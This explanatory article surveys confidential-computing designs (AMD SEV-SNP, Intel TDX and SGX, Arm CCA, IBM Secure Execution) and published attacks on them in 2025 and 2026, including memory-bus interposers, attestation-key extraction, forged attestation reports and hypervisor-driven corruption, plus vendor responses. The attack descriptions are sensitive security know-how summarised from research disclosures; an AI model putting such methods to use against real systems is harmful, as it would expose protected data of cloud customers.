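Microsoft offers a preview of confidential computing on Vera that keeps out the data center's operator but does not protect a guest from its host. Microsoft announced it in *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors. The customer gets a bare machine and controls its host operating system, which is inside the TCB. For a demonstration, Microsoft planned to collect attestation evidence from the processor and four GPUs, check it against an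 Nvidia root certificate and then run a model with 397 billion parameters.

### The four trust boundaries compared

The table covers what each vendor supplies, not the guest's own software. AMD published source code for its SEV firmware in 2023, starting with the fourth generation of EPYC, but AMD's and Intel's microcode remains closed.

| Design | Trusted hardware | Trusted firmware | Is its code public? | Memory encryption | Attestation signer |
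|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD processor, including the Secure Processor | Secure Processor firmware and microcode | partly | separate key for each guest | Secure Processor |
| Intel TDX | Intel processor, including SGX | TDX module, its loaders, SGX system enclaves and microcode | mostly, except microcode | separate key for each guest | SGX Quoting Enclave |
| Arm CCA | processor from the chip's maker | Root monitor and Realm Management Monitor | reference versions only | depends on the chip; on by default in Cobalt 200 | Realm Management Monitor for the realm, a protected part of the chip for the platform |
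| IBM Secure Execution | IBM Z or LinuxONE processor | ultravisor | no | all main memory, from the z16 on | none; the ultravisor returns a keyed hash, and IBM signs the host key document |

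## Where have the boundaries been broken, and how do the vendors answer?

The trust boundaries of TDX, SEV-SNP and server SGX all run between the processor and its memory chips. The processor encrypts whatever crosses the boundary, so someone who has the machine should gain nothing by tapping the wires or chips. In 2025 and 2026, researchers attached cheap circuit boards to those wires and read protected data, changed it or forged attestation reports. Other researchers broke SEV-SNP without touching the memory. AMD and Intel have patched most of the software flaws, but they maintain that their products don't promise protection against attacks on the memory wires.

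### Encryption that repeats itself

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so a program that writes the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext both times. An eavesdropper cannot decrypt the ciphertext but can recognize it when it reappears. If a program keeps reading one of a few known values, the eavesdropper can build a dictionary that maps each ciphertext to its value.

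In WireTap (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University attacked SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. They put an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module to record the traffic. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, they could then produce attestation reports that looked the same as a genuine enclave's.

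The same group extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and called it TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, describe how they built the interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and soldering irons. Their setup cost less than $1,000, compared with around $170,000 in earlier work's estimate. The attacker must also control the host's operating system to steer the data they want onto the one memory channel the interposer can observe.

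The researchers mainly targeted a signing key. Signing uses the elliptic curve multiplication Q = nP, which careful programmers write to take the same time for every secret n. One common method handles n several bits at a time and fetches a precomputed multiple of P from a table for each group of bits. Timing therefore doesn't reveal n, but each table entry has its own ciphertext, so the traffic on the wires shows which entry the program fetched. From a single signature, the researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key of an Intel machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. This key certifies the keys that sign the machine's SGX and TDX reports.

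With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for software running without any protection. They also passed off the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem, uses TDX to stop operators from exploiting users' pending transactions, but the researchers showed that a malicious operator could trade ahead of those users undetected. On Secret, a blockchain for private contracts, all the validating machines share one master key. The researchers obtained it by extracting another key directly from an enclave, so repairing Intel's attestation system alone would not have protected Secret.

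AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a guest's memory. It doesn't stop an attacker who reads the wires between the processor and memory. By doing this, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a SEV-SNP guest on a Zen 5 processor.

### Memory that returns the wrong data

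WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic, whereas Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters it. It uses a board that makes two different addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can copy ciphertext from one protected region into another. Intel and AMD had fixed a similar attack, BadRAM (2024), with software, but this board can start redirecting addresses after the start-up checks are over. Keysight reports that the attackers could read and write SGX enclave memory in plaintext on Intel machines and falsify SEV-SNP attestation on AMD machines. KU Leuven says the weakness lies in the hardware architecture and is therefore hard to fix.

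DDR5's new command format makes this address trick impractical. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, instead makes the memory module discard writes without the processor detecting the error. If the module discards an update to a patient's allergies, the database later reads back the old list. The integrity tree in early SGX would have detected this replay attack.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, got furthest on TDX. When the TDX module sets up a new page table for a guest, it first fills the table with empty entries. If those writes disappear, the table keeps whatever the attacker left in that memory beforehand, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any location in the server's memory. The researchers used this in two ways:

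- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation showed nothing unusual.
- They overwrote the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. A hospital that checked the report would send its decryption key to a copy of its database with a backdoor in it.

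TDX's optional authentication codes stop the debug attack but not the forged measurement, because the attacker's virtual machine alters data encrypted under its own key. The board also makes the processor accept old data on server SGX and SEV-SNP, but De Meulemeester and colleagues forged attestation only on TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack was the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, not just its secrecy.

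| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory | Affected systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | about $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX on third-generation Xeon |
| Battering RAM | under €50 | DDR4 | SGX on third-generation Xeon; SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; SEV-SNP on Zen 5 EPYC |
| DDRop | $159 in parts | DDR5 | TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP |

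### Is the machine's owner an attacker?

Intel and AMD both answered the physical attacks of 2025 by calling them out of scope. Intel stood by its earlier statement to that effect in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it did not plan any mitigations and pointed to a table in its 2020 SEV-SNP technical paper that already excluded physical attacks. Both companies expect the data center to keep intruders away from the hardware. According to SecurityWeek, Intel also urged customers to protect their machines physically in its reply to Battering RAM, and said that the multi-key memory encryption in some Xeons can help.

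The researchers object that customers buy the protection to guard against the data center's operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker needs one brief visit to install the attack board and can do the rest through software. They say the attacker could be a technician or contractor with access to the racks, someone who tampers with the hardware during delivery, or a government that compels access. KU Leuven adds that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

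The vendors also set a narrower scope than their own industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium, which includes attacks that monitor the memory wires, as WireTap and TEE.fail do.

How much this matters depends on who holds the machine. Someone who wanted the hospital's records from a large cloud provider would have to get a board into the right server, past the provider's guards and staff. That is a real obstacle, but it comes from the provider's discipline rather than the processor. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain networks let anyone join with their own hardware, as long as it passes attestation. An attacker can then own the machine and work on it at home, so the guarded data center that the vendors rely on does not protect those networks.

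Even a guarded data center does not fully protect the hospital once attestation keys leak. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key in private and use it to sign attestation reports for any computer, without going near the hospital's provider. The hospital's database would still be safe in the guarded building, but the hospital could no longer be sure it was connecting to a server there. Intel can revoke a leaked key only after learning of the leak.

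Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors, according to Chuang and colleagues, who expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Vendors do sometimes fix attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a way to run unauthorized code on the company's Secure Processor that requires physical access. AMD called this outside its threat model too, but released fixes from December 2025 as an extra layer of defense.

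### Attacks from the host's software

SEV-SNP's threat model includes attacks that need only a malicious hypervisor and malicious host firmware. Several such attacks target the brief period at start-up when the Secure Processor fills in the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page. Once the table is complete, it includes entries that protect the pages it is stored in. Until then, other mechanisms have to protect those pages.

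Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zurich found a gap between those mechanisms. In *RMPocalypse*, a hypervisor prepares a write in the processor's cache during start-up, and the write reaches the table after the temporary barrier is removed. A single write was enough to undermine SEV-SNP's guarantees. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD released fixes in October 2025.

Researchers at Shinde's university then developed a series of attacks on the Infinity Fabric, AMD's network for moving data between the parts of a chip. The *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces them to a design built for speed that doesn't meet the needs of security. Fabricked corrupted the table by misdirecting the Secure Processor's writes. AMD fixed that, but *Mior* (2026) presents a separate flaw with a similar effect. The attackers sent the Secure Processor's writes to a graphics card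 they controlled. The card could return the expected values when the Secure Processor read them back, so start-up finished without errors while part of the real table stayed blank.

The hypervisor could then rewrite the table's protections. The team turned on debugging in a confidential VM where it was prohibited, then read and changed the VM's memory. In a second test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious one, which then passed attestation as the harmless one. The debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The team suspects that Zen 3 and Zen 4 are also vulnerable but had no machine of either kind whose BIOS it could change. An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card, all of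 which a cloud operator has.

SKYFALL, made public in the same week of November 2026, leaks data through the processor's cache. AMD processors use a short hash of an address to predict where in the cache its data is, and two addresses can share a hash. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software can exploit such a collision to read data it isn't allowed to access. If the hypervisor deliberately makes a confidential VM fail to start, part of the guest's saved state stays in the cache, and the hypervisor can recover it. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine with an EPYC processor. They had altered the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead run the guest one step at a time until the key appeared.

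AMD dates its firmware fix for Mior and its microcode fix for SKYFALL to 12 August 2026, three months before the attacks became public. But customers are supposed to get the BIOS update from their server's manufacturer, and AMD didn't plan to deliver the update packages until November for SKYFALL and December for Mior. A rented server can therefore remain unpatched for months after a fix exists.

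In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues used the host to change a SEV-SNP guest's stack pointer, the register that tells a program where to find its local data and where to return after a function. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the fixed microcode and the lowest version number that an attestation report should contain, so the hospital can refuse an unpatched machine. Another flaw could let the host make the Secure Processor read stale data from memory, so that a guest lost its latest changes. The effect resembles DDRop's, but the attack needs no board. *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists this flaw among those with fixes in June 2026.

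This system of updates and version numbers failed on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that runs code on the Secure Processor and extracts the chip's secret seed. Anyone with the seed can calculate the report-signing key for any firmware version, including one that fixes the flaw. A report from that chip therefore no longer proves that its firmware has been updated, and installing an update after the seed has leaked doesn't solve the problem.

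Intel's TDX has had flaws too. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a problem with overlapping protected memory ranges in some Xeon 6 processors. An attacker who already controlled System Management Mode, a privileged mode for the machine's firmware, could use it to compromise the confidentiality and integrity of data. Intel rated the flaw as high severity, although an attacker would also need inside knowledge. An Intel employee found the flaw, and Intel released microcode to fix it. More software attacks have been published against AMD's design, but this is partly because of where outside researchers have looked, so the count is not a reliable measure of which design is more secure.

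Both vendors' designs also leave some side channels open on purpose. TDXRay, a research tool, lets a host track which parts of memory a TDX guest uses, down to single cache blocks. In its response, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says comparable techniques against SEV-SNP are already known and out of scope, and advises developers to write code whose behavior does not depend on secrets. SKYFALL, by contrast, got a patch because it exposed the data itself and not just a program's pattern of access to it.

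### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Attestation can mislead the hospital even if nobody has forged anything. The hospital's database has the same measurement on every machine that runs it, whether that machine is in the provider's data center or an attacker's garage, because the hash does not include the machine's location or owner. A chip's identity number would help only if the hospital had a trustworthy list of its provider's chips.

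Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues studied what this means for attested TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and attested TLS also gives the client evidence that the server is a genuine TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none stopped a relay attack. A client could verify a legitimate server and then encrypt its data to a malicious one. For the hospital, every check in the attestation procedure could succeed and the patient records could still go to an attacker.

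The flaw affects systems in use, including Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, is adding formal verification to its work on attested connections. That should catch errors in the protocol, but a protocol can only check the information it receives, and a standard measurement doesn't include location.

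Some blockchain projects have begun to add that information. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches: checking that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, and accepting only individual processors on an approved list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence of which data center a confidential VM runs in. Such checks would also limit the damage from a leaked attestation key, since a forged report alone would no longer be enough.

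### What formal verification of SEV covers

Testing finds flaws but cannot show that none remain. Google's review of TDX examined 81 possible avenues of attack and confirmed 10 security flaws, but gave no guarantee about the rest. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026), whose co-author Das works at AMD, tries to provide such a guarantee for AMD's design. It translates AMD's specification into a mathematical model and uses automated tools to check that the model preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability. The model starts from the original SEV and adds the main protections of SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, including encrypted registers, page validation and version numbers that detect old copies of memory. It leaves out SEV-TIO, the extension for trusted devices.

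Such a result applies to the specification and assumes that the chip behaves as specified. The attacks of 2026 mostly broke that assumption. During Mior, the Secure Processor issued the right writes, but they went to a graphics card. During DDRop, the processor sent the write, but the memory module discarded it. A model in which writes always arrive would pass every check without revealing either attack. The work by Weerasena and colleagues is useful against mistakes in the specification itself, such as the missing page check that made SEVered possible in 2018. Covering the newer attacks would require modeling the chip's internal network and memory that doesn't behave as specified.

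### CCA and Secure Execution have had less scrutiny

None of the teams behind these attacks tested Arm's CCA or IBM's Secure Execution. The simplest explanation for CCA is that server chips with it reached the market only in 2026, and few customers can create a realm yet. By contrast, researchers have studied SEV since 2017 on servers they could buy and take apart. A mainframe is much harder to bring into a laboratory, and IBM keeps its ultravisor's source code secret, so outsiders have had little chance to examine Secure Execution.

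The short list of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that either design is safer. CCA leaves memory encryption to the chip's maker. If a maker chooses encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, or that doesn't protect against replaying old data, attacks like TEE.fail and DDRop could apply to that chip, so researchers would have to test each chip separately. CCA also has a counterpart to the start-up phase that failed in SEV-SNP, since its granule protection table must be filled in before it can protect anything. We won't know whether that step is sound until people with the hardware try to break it.
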